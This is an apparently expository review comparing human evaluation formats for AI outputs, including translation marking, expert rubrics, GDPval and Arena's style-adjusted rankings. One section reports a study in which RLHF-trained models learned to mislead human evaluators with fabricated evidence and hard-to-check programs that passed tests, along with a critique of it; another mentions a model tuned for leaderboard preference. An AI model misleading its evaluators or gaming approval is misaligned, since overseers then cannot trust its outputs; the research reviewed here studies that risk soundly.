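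The same three translators judged each document in all three formats, so differences in skill or taste between people can't explain the results. The researchers chose five pairs of systems for each language pair. An automatic measure had rated the two systems in each pair about equally good, which made the test hard, as is appropriate for leading models. To compare the formats, the researchers turned each translator's marks into a verdict that one translation was better or that the two were tied.

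| | Single marking | Side-by-side marking | Choosing the better one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha), Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement, English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Same error marked in both translations, Chinese to English | 27% | 68% | – |
| Same error marked in both translations, English to German | 45% | 79% | – |
| Ties, Chinese to English | 7% | 17% | 19% |
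| Ties, English to German | 7% | 12% | 16% |

The third and fourth rows measure how consistently each translator treated the two texts. If both translations of an article get a minister's title wrong, for example, a consistent translator would mark the mistake in both. When translators saw one text at a time, they often marked a shared error in one translation and missed it in the other, which made equally good translations look different. Seeing the texts together removed much of this inconsistency, which also explains why there were more ties.

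Translators became more consistent even between translations they had not seen side by side. For Chinese to English, this consistency rose from 27% to 47%. Song and colleagues suggest that comparing texts sharpened the translators' standards. But they had collected the single marks a year earlier for a different purpose, so practice or seeing the same articles again may explain some of the improvement.

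Side-by-side marking had the highest agreement for both languages, although only the German gain was large. The researchers suggest that marking errors makes translators spell out the basis of their verdict, whereas choosing a winner requires them to weigh accuracy, style and other qualities in their heads, which is harder with long texts. For English to German, agreement on the better translation fell from 0.31 for the shortest third of segments to 0.16 for the longest. With side-by-side marking, it fell only from 0.36 to 0.28.

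A further reason is that error marking weighs faults the same way for everyone. Suppose translation A contains one mistranslation and translation B contains three awkward phrases. Two translators may spot the same problems but choose different winners, because one cares more about accuracy and the other about style. If they mark errors instead, the standard weights give A five penalty points and B three, so both translators' results favour B. Only side-by-side marking combines these weights with comparison, which removes inconsistency in what translators notice.

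That kind of agreement comes partly from the scoring formula. If an awkward phrase counted as two points instead of one, both translators would favour A and agree just as well. The higher alpha is therefore better evidence that the format is reliable than that its results are correct.

Some evidence suggests that the side-by-side view also exposed real errors. For Chinese to English, translators marked more major accuracy errors than they had when marking one translation at a time. Some of these were the same mistakes under a different label, but when the researchers reviewed 50 segments from one system, they found many that had gone unmarked the first time. An omission is much easier to see when the missing phrase appears in the other translation. If both translations leave it out, translators can find the omission only by checking the source text.

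The choice of format hardly affected how the systems ranked. The same system came out ahead under all three formats in all five Chinese–English pairs and in four of the five English–German pairs. In the fifth, translators who only chose a winner narrowly preferred the other system, but the difference was well within the range of chance. Song and colleagues estimate that choosing a winner costs about a third less than single marking, so it is a sensible option for anyone who needs a ranking but not a list of errors.

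These results exclude one Chinese–English translator who marked far more errors than the others, which cut the number of segments from 377 to 220. The exclusion is defensible, but it removed the kind of difference between people that a good format should be able to handle.

A newer experiment, *Contrastive ESA* (2026), suggests that side-by-side marking need not be slow. It used a simpler scheme, in which people mark errors and then give each translation an overall score. Showing three translations together instead of one at a time cut the average time per translation from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds and increased agreement. Evaluators probably save time because they need to understand the source text only once.

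### Overall preferences and separate criteria

Hwang and colleagues studied what separate criteria add to an overall ranking. Five experts, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree, read three research reports at a time and awarded them gold, silver and bronze medals. The reports came from six AI systems and covered 200 computer science questions. Two experts judged each set of three reports.

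The experts' agreement of 55.0%, or 82.9% under the lenient rule for ties, is less worrying than it looks. If that rule gave full credit when only one expert declared a tie, the experts preferred opposite reports on just 17% of pairs. On another 28%, one expert declared a tie and the other chose a report, which is a much smaller problem when both reports are good.

For the four separate criteria, experts flagged irrelevant passages, rated how fully the report covered the answer, and checked whether the citations for five to eight central claims supported those claims and whether each citation was relevant. Evaluating a set of three reports this way took about 90 minutes, compared with 45 to 50 minutes for medals alone.

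The researchers used both kinds of judgement to check their automatic grader, which scores the same four qualities. The table shows how often its score for each quality agreed with the experts, on questions near their field and on questions they had written themselves:

| Quality scored by the grader | Near field: medals | Near field: same quality | Own questions: medals | Own questions: same quality |
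|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance of passages | 32% | 43% | 23% | 55% |
| Coverage | 25% | 58% | 25% | 60% |
| Relevance of citations | 53% | 50% | 49% | 51% |
| Support for claims | 43% | 63% | 49% | 53% |

Many of these differences could be due to chance, but the gaps in coverage and the gap in relevance on the experts' own questions are too large for that.

Medals work better for ranking systems than for judging a single pair of reports, because they combine several qualities that each expert weighs differently. One expert's medals followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another gave much more weight to whether the citations supported the claims. The verdict on a single pair may therefore depend on which expert read it. Over hundreds of pairs, these differences partly cancel out, and a system that does well on most of the qualities will win more medals.

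When experts react to presentation in the same way, their reactions don't cancel out. Elicit's reformatted reports may have caused such a shared reaction, since the experts ranked Elicit fifth of the six systems while the grader ranked it second. Disagreement between experts doesn't fully explain the poor results on single reports. Even when both experts gave the same verdict, the correlation with the grader was only 0.36 for single reports, compared with 0.60 for whole systems.

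Deeper expertise changed how experts treated their disagreements with the grader. In a follow-up, they reviewed 151 passages whose relevance they and the grader had judged differently, often with the grader's reasons in front of them. They could keep their own verdict, switch to the grader's or call the matter subjective. They kept their own verdict only about 16% of the time, both near their field and on their own questions. They were more likely to switch near their field and more likely to call the difference subjective on their own questions.

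Part of this may be deference to a plausible explanation, as in the experiments on AI assistance. But a specialist also knows better which details could matter in the field, so may see more passages as open to argument. Agreement with the grader doesn't show who was right in either case.

Small differences in the task also mattered. In the main experiment, experts chose which claims to check, so they often judged different sentences from the grader. When the researchers showed 15 other scientists the claims the grader had seen, the scientists agreed with the grader on 69% of the claims and 75% of the citations. Before comparing people with an automatic grader, researchers should make sure that both are answering the same question about the same text.

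### When comparing takes longer

Popp and colleagues, at the German research institute Fraunhofer IIS, found the opposite of what the lawyers' study found about time. They randomly assigned 20 people to four formats, five to each. The participants used ten criteria, including correctness, completeness and readability, to judge eight short answers to a question about listening tests. Four models had written the answers from a page on the institute's intranet.

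| Format | Average time |
|---|---|
| Rating each text from 1 to 5 | 26 min |
| Saying whether each text meets each criterion | 33 min |
| Picking the best and worst of four | 38 min |
| Comparing every pair | 61 min |

The participants who compared texts took about 13 seconds per decision, while those who rated texts took about 20. The comparison group took longer overall only because the researchers had them judge every pair, which meant 280 decisions each (28 pairs on ten criteria) instead of 80. Three of the five found this tedious, and some began to skim.

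The lawyers judged three outputs at a time, and three is the only number for which there are exactly as many pairs as outputs. At the lawyers' median speeds, the totals for larger sets would be:

| Outputs | Pairs | Comparing every pair | Scoring every output with a rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 min | 14 min |
| 5 | 10 | 19 min | 24 min |
| 6 | 15 | 29 min | 28 min |
| 8 | 28 | 54 min | 38 min |

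The finding that comparison takes 40% of the time applies to a single judgement, not necessarily to a whole evaluation. Comparing every pair stops saving time at about six outputs, although comparing only a well-chosen subset of pairs extends the saving to larger sets.

GPT-4 ranked first and Mistral-7B last in all four formats, but the order of Llama 2 and Luminous depended on the format. The paper reports no correlation between the model rankings from pairwise comparison and best-worst scaling, which is hard to reconcile with the rankings it describes. Popp and colleagues acknowledge that five people per format are too few to settle the order of similar models.

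They estimate that comparing four models reliably would cost €169 with ratings and €3,673 with pairwise comparisons. Most of the difference comes from the number of people they think each format needs, 32 for ratings and 299 for comparisons. They derived those numbers from the same groups of five, so the estimates could easily be wrong by a large factor.

Their evidence that all four formats are valid has a more basic problem. They checked each format's ranking of the texts against an automatic measure of each text's similarity to a reference answer. But they had used the same measure to choose the worst text from each model, so any format that let people recognise a bad text would have done well on this check.

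The interviews, which were more informative, showed that almost half of the participants had trouble judging whether a text was "honest", which they associated with feelings or the author's intentions. Several couldn't tell readability from fluency, or comprehensibility from understandability. No answer format would have solved this, because people have to know what a criterion means before they can rate or compare anything on it.

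### Physicians' rubrics and professionals' comparisons

Two widely used tests of AI models illustrate rubric scoring and pairwise comparison. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses rubrics written by physicians to score answers in medical conversations. In GDPval, professionals compare a model's work with that of a person in the same occupation.

HealthBench's criteria describe what an answer should or shouldn't contain. Some apply to one conversation, and 34 "consensus" criteria apply to many. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used the rubrics to grade Google's AI-written search summaries. It graded a typical summary on 12 criteria. About 85% of all the criteria were specific to a conversation, and about 30% described content to avoid. Physicians write the criteria, but a language model, originally GPT-4.1, grades answers against them.

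This makes the test cheap to repeat, if the model's decisions are sound. OpenAI checked them against 60,896 decisions by physicians on the consensus criteria. GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.709, the average of its F1 scores for "met" and "not met". *MeditronFO* (2026) calculated that the physicians reached only 0.672 when measured against each other. The grader therefore agrees with physicians about as well as they agree among themselves. However, physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion, even when the criterion is written down.

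Physicians applying similar rubrics in other studies have agreed somewhat more. Agreement averaged 0.77 for two groups in *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) reports agreement of 0.756, corresponding to a kappa of 0.51, for two physicians working on a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench.

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) attributes only 2.4% of the variation in these decisions to some physicians being stricter than others, and 15.8% to some criteria being easier to meet. The remaining 81.8% includes real differences between answers as well as disagreement over particular cases. The 2.4% figure matters most for the choice of format, because it suggests that physicians differ little in strictness when they make yes-or-no decisions on written criteria, so switching to comparison would remove little variation.

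Differences in severity can return when an automatic grader applies the rubric. *MeditronFO* used a different grader from OpenAI's and scored OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 6.4 points lower on the consensus criteria than OpenAI had reported. On the full test, it scored the model higher at its lowest reasoning setting than OpenAI had reported for its highest. Rubric scores can be compared only when the same grader produced them, even though they look absolute.

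In GDPval, professionals judge the work. Patwardhan and colleagues had each model complete each of the 220 tasks in the public set three times, and three experts judged each result. That required 1,980 comparisons per model, at more than an hour each, or about a year's work for one full-time expert. The researchers didn't need to define good work in advance for 44 occupations, which would have been very difficult. The experts could consider accuracy, layout, tone and anything else that mattered in the job.

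The study's design reduces the usual weaknesses of pairwise comparison. Model outputs are always compared with a professional's work, so a win means more than it would against another weak model. Experts also explained their choices, and the researchers sorted the explanations to find out why models lost. GPT-5 lost mostly because of poor formatting, while Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they hadn't followed instructions.

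The researchers then asked other experts how bad GPT-5's losing work was, and the experts most often rated it acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic", a category that covered mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis. A win rate alone would not show these differences in severity.

The experts didn't know which model had produced the work, but they could sometimes have guessed. OpenAI's models often used long dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Such clues can influence the result less when a rubric has narrow criteria.

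Studies are also beginning to combine the two approaches. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value that AI produces per unit of energy, kept GDPval's comparisons with professional work but replaced the expert judges with a small Gemini model and gave it a rubric for each task. This greatly lowers the cost. Three AI judges agreed with each other on 72% to 77% of verdicts, though this doesn't show how often professionals would have agreed with them.

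### Which part of the format matters?

"Comparison" and "scoring" usually differ in two ways at once. Evaluators see either one output or several together, and they give either an overall verdict or a set of detailed ones. Sorting the studies by both makes their results easier to reconcile:

| | Overall verdict | Criteria or error marks |
|---|---|---|
| **One output at a time** | – | Lawyers' rubric scores; single marking of translations; ratings in Popp and colleagues |
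| **Outputs together** | Lawyers' comparisons; choosing the better translation; medals in Hwang and colleagues; GDPval | Side-by-side marking of translations; comparisons in Popp and colleagues |

The lawyers' study showed outputs together and also asked for only an overall verdict, so it can't show which change helped. The translation study tests the changes separately. For English to German, showing two translations together while keeping the error marks raised agreement from 0.23 to 0.36. Then dropping the marks lowered it to 0.24. For Chinese to English, the changes were in the same direction but very small. This suggests that seeing outputs together makes judgements more reliable, while giving only an overall verdict mainly saves time.

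The formats also differ in what they let an expert report. Translators who see only one text can still mark any error they notice, and their marks ranked systems much as the other formats did. Lawyers with a rubric could give credit only for the items it listed, and their pooled scores were little better than chance. Rubrics may therefore have done poorly more because their lists of criteria were closed than because the lawyers judged one output at a time.

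Among evaluators with similar expertise, the answer format often has little effect on which system ranks higher, unless the criteria miss the differences between the systems. It has more effect on whether people agree about a single output, how long they take and what a developer can learn from the result. None of these studies had lawyers or doctors apply a rubric to two outputs side by side, with space to note anything the rubric had left out. This is probably the most promising format to test next, because side-by-side marking worked well for translators.

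## Whether preferences track quality or appearance

The main criticism of pairwise comparison is that it rewards length, neat formatting, confidence and fluency, especially when evaluators can't check what an answer says. In one case, lawyers stopped preferring "excellent" memos once the weaker ones were longer. The problem could be worse on a public site such as Arena, where people can vote without checking anything.

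### How a small visible difference decides

Suppose the answer recommending paracetamol is one plain sentence, while the answer recommending ibuprofen has a friendly opening and a tidy list. The Bradley–Terry model can be extended to include appearance:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(v × Δq + c × Δs))

Here Δq is how much better A is in substance, and Δs is how much better it looks. The weight v reflects how clearly evaluators can see the difference in substance, and c reflects how much appearance sways them. Suppose the safe answer is better by 3 in substance and worse by 1 in appearance, and c is 0.5. Pharmacists (v = 1) would choose the safe answer 92% of the time, while people who have never heard of the drug interaction (v = 0) would choose it 38% of the time.

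When v is 0, substance has no effect in the formula, and any visible difference decides the result. Even if c is only 0.1, the safe answer gets just 47.5% of votes, and the dangerous answer would almost certainly win a poll of 10,000 people. This happens even if people care only slightly about formatting, as long as they have nothing else to judge by.

Under the same formula, appearance does little harm when v × Δq is large. If one program has a broken button and the other works, a prettier colour scheme won't change many votes. Appearance matters more when answers are close in quality or their faults are hard to see, and both cases are probably more common now that leading models make fewer obvious mistakes.

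### How Arena turns votes into ranks

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) write that they chose comparison because it is hard to get a large and changing public to follow one grading rubric. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* that it had more than 10 million votes by June 2026.

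Visitors can continue the conversation before they vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists four voting buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The site selects which models to show. Chiang and colleagues made it show closely matched models together more often, because it takes more votes to tell them apart, and weighted each vote to correct for the uneven selection.

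Each fitted Bradley–Terry score has a margin of error, which gives a range for the model's score. A model's rank is 1 plus the number of models that are clearly better, meaning that their range lies entirely above its own. If one model's range is 1,390 to 1,410 and another's is 1,400 to 1,425, the ranges overlap, so neither model is clearly better and they can share a rank.

### When experts checked the votes

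Chiang and colleagues tested the votes by asking Berkeley graduate students to judge 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and each of two weaker models. These "experts" didn't know which model wrote each answer. They checked facts with a search engine, which took three to five minutes per battle.

| | Against Llama-2-13B | Against GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Voters agreed with expert 1 | 72.8% | 73.8% |
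| Voters agreed with expert 2 | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| Experts agreed with each other | 89.8% | 79.4% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's win rate with voters | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| Its win rate with expert 1 | 89.4% | 82.5% |
| Its win rate with expert 2 | 86.9% | 89.4% |

The researchers concluded that the votes were of decent quality, but GPT-4-Turbo won so often that high agreement with the experts was easy to reach. With ties excluded, someone who voted for GPT-4-Turbo every time without reading anything would have matched the experts on 83% to 89% of battles, more than the real voters did in any of the four comparisons.

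Voters still favoured the better model in both cases, though by a smaller margin than the experts did. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors, as critics of pairwise comparison would predict. The search engine and extra time may have contributed as much to the experts' advantage as their education did.

### Adjusting the scores for style

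In August 2024 LMSYS, the organisation that then ran Arena, tried to separate style from substance. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the method, which adds the difference in style to the Bradley–Terry model as if it were another contestant. For length alone, the formula is

log-odds that A wins = (q_A − q_B) + γ × z

where z is based on (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B). Dividing by the total makes the difference relative. Two answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) differ by only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The computer estimates γ together with the models' scores. It can tell them apart because the same two models meet many times, and sometimes one writes the longer answer and sometimes the other. If a model wins more often when its answer is longer, γ absorbs the extra wins and the model's own score falls.

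LMSYS adjusted for length and for the number of headings, lists and bold passages. Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists. If the features are scaled to a standard deviation of 1, as seems likely, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival wins about 56% of the time when the models are otherwise equal. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists was higher (0.111), probably because long answers tend to contain more lists.

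The adjustment moved some models a long way:

| Model | Original rank | Rank after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

These models are now old, but the table shows how much a ranking can depend on style even when nobody cheats. Other sites make similar corrections. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes how the company's rival leaderboard adjusts for length, formatting and how long answers take to load.

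The most common reply to the charge is that longer answers are often better. An answer about headaches, for example, may be longer because it asks what other medicines the person takes. LMSYS acknowledges this problem, noting that a step-by-step explanation could make the answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. The adjustment can't distinguish useful length from padding, so it probably takes some deserved credit away from thorough models. LMSYS proposed randomised trials to resolve the question. One trial could show voters the same answer with and without padding, and another could remove useful details while keeping the length the same.

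The adjustment can also miss aspects of style that nobody has measured. In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emojis and tone to it. Very positive answers had beaten neutral ones 64% of the time, but this raw figure also reflects the quality of the models that wrote cheerfully. In the regression, the coefficients for tone were much smaller than the one for length (0.029 for a very positive tone, compared with 0.238), and the emoji coefficient was almost zero. Even so, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose.

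The Llama case shows how developers can respond to a leaderboard. In a statement quoted by the programmer Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the publicly released version as a separate entry and tightened its policy.

If voters can't see the errors, two models with the same style but very different accuracy will get about the same score, even after a perfect adjustment for style. The adjustment can't add information that the voters never had.

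### Does comparison make the problem worse?

All of this could be a problem with human judgement in general. A study can attribute it to pairwise comparison only if it shows that the same evaluators are less swayed by appearance when they score answers one at a time.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, but their judges were four open LLMs from the Llama and Qwen families. Each judge first assessed pairs of answers. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering to the user, and the judge assessed the pair again. The judges reversed their verdict in about 35% of cases when they compared the answers and in about 9% when they scored each from 1 to 7. The three kinds of rewriting had almost the same effect, and the larger judges were no more resistant than the smaller ones.

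In a second test, the judges had to assess only whether the answers followed the formatting instructions. Both answers followed all of them, so the correct verdict was a tie. The judges gave both answers the same score 85% to 93% of the time, but when comparing the answers, they declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, even though they had that option.

Comparison might have this effect because it can pick up differences too small to change a score. Suppose two answers differ only in tone, the assertive tone adds 0.3 points to an evaluator's impression, and there is no noise. An evaluator who compares the answers will always choose the assertive one. An evaluator who scores them in whole points will give both the same score about 70% of the time and the assertive one a higher score the other 30%.

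But rounding also hides a real improvement of 0.3 points. A judge that gave every answer a 6 would never be distracted, but it couldn't tell good answers from bad ones. The flip rates therefore show only that scoring responds less to these changes, not that it is better overall. Some of the flips may also have been deserved, since a rewrite can make an answer clearer as well as more assertive. To choose between formats, Tripathi and colleagues would need to compare how much each responds to real improvements with how much it responds to distractions.

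People may not flip at the same rates. In the study by Smith and colleagues, people did favour longer replies more strongly when comparing replies than when rating them, but the longer replies may have been better.

### Confident answers and missed errors

Appearance also affects absolute ratings. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), crowd workers saw two answers at a time but judged each separately. One group gave overall scores from 1 to 5, and another marked whether each answer contained errors such as false facts or repetition.

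The researchers had secretly told the models to answer cautiously, assertively or in their normal way. They also checked a sample of answers carefully themselves. Leaving out answers in which the model refused to help, the shares with a factual error were:

| Tone of the answers | According to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
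| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers found the fewest errors where the researchers found the most. The workers were instructed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but a confident answer probably gave them less reason to do so. The researchers' figures are rough, because each comes from only about 50 or 60 answers and the researchers knew what they were testing. Still, the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to be due to chance.

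The same study suggests that a bad impression of one aspect of an answer can also affect how people judge other aspects. Workers were more likely to mark an answer as factually wrong when it belonged to a different question, although being irrelevant doesn't make an answer false. Error marking and rubrics can therefore reflect an overall impression even though they cover one fault at a time. Refusing to answer lowered a model's overall scores the most, while factual errors had a much lower weight.

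Expertise helps only if the expert can see the fault and takes the time to look for it. Experts have a higher v in the formula above, but their c isn't zero, as the lawyers' preference for longer memos suggests.

### Training a model to win approval

Bias does more damage when developers train on people's judgements, because training reinforces whatever earns approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this by using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train small models to answer questions about long stories or write programs. For the stories, they used two reward models, one based on people's judgements of similar answers and the other on Arena votes. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, to imitate how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

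People then judged whether single answers were correct. They had three minutes and the full story for each question, or ten minutes and the chance to run each program. Training raised their approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. The table shows how often people approved wrong answers:

| Source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
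| Judgements of story answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two simple tests of each program | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models produced more convincing fabricated evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' work, so they hadn't become lazier.

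In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later cast doubt on what caused these results. They found that the training code had cut the stories to 482 tokens, although they averaged about 5,000. By GPT-4o's assessment, more than 85% of the shortened stories left the model being trained without enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the stories at all, so they couldn't check the answers against them.

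Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with Arena-style rewards, full stories and a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it stayed at about 50%. When they shortened the stories again and kept the new model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising rewards and falling accuracy didn't return. They tested only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the part with human evaluators. They accept that training on human feedback can create incentives to mislead people.

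The original finding that human evaluators approved more wrong answers still stands for the models Wen and colleagues trained. But those models learned under conditions a careful developer would avoid. A reward model without access to the story can only reward how an argument sounds, which is the case where v is 0. Together, the two studies suggest that giving the grader the facts can matter more than whether its training data came from comparisons or ratings.

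### Measuring liking and measuring correctness

Whether a preference for long, friendly answers is a mistake depends on what the evaluation is for. If a company wants to know which chatbot people will enjoy using, users are the right evaluators, even if an expert thinks they ought to prefer shorter answers. Length, lists and tone are part of what the company wants to measure, so the unadjusted Arena score may be more useful than the adjusted one.

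The company still needs to ask the right users. Chiang and colleagues expected Arena's voters to be mainly AI hobbyists and researchers, whose taste may differ from that of pensioners or schoolchildren. Taste also depends on the setting. *Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 1.17 million answers on Reddit and the question-and-answer sites Zhihu and Quora. Answers with more emotional appeal and more striking expression tended to get more votes, while explicit reasoning had a weak negative association with votes. Language models writing answers meant to be popular added more reasoning instead. The votes were public and partly reflect who saw an answer, so they don't measure preference directly, and they don't measure accuracy at all.

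If the target is correctness or safety, people's preferences are only indirect evidence, and their value depends on how often voters notice the errors that matter. Suppose a developer fixes a factual error in 10% of a model's answers, and voters notice the improvement half the time. The new version wins the comparisons where they notice and splits the rest evenly, for a win rate of 52.5%. If the developer instead makes every answer one standard deviation longer, the 2024 coefficient implies a win rate of about 56%. A developer who follows the unadjusted score will choose the longer answers, even without intending to mislead anyone.

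Responses that people like can also carry risks that their ratings don't reveal. For example, lay people rated emotional support about equally helpful whether or not the model tended to take the user's side.

Arena itself now measures more than votes. Arena's *Product Changelog* and Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* list several additions from 2026:

| Addition | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Agent Arena (June) | Behaviour while models carry out tasks, such as users downloading files, retrying or showing disapproval |
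| Factuality (July) | The accuracy of answers alongside people's preferences |
| AutoEvals (July) | What reward models based on millions of Arena preferences predict |
| Alignment Index (October) | Unauthorised actions, false attribution and claims to have finished work that wasn't done |

AutoEvals predicts what voters would like, so its scores probably reflect their tastes. Agent Arena's signals are closer to usefulness, since people presumably want the files they download, but they may not know whether the contents are right. Factuality and the Alignment Index are meant to measure something other than what voters prefer.

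These measures can also go wrong. One Agent Arena score measured how quickly a model recovered from a mistake on the command line, so a model that made no mistakes earned no credit. Arena changed the score in October 2026 to count failures per command. Votes can be biased too. In May, Arena reported that when it turned ordinary chats into battles, voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model in the earlier conversation. It controlled for both biases in the regression, as it had done with length.

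Separate scores for liking and accuracy show a developer what has changed. If a new version wins 56% of votes against the old one but makes as many factual errors, it has become more pleasant to use but no more accurate. That may be a good reason to release a chatbot that suggests films, but if the chatbot advises people on warfarin, the developer should first find out whether the more pleasant answers make people less likely to check the advice.
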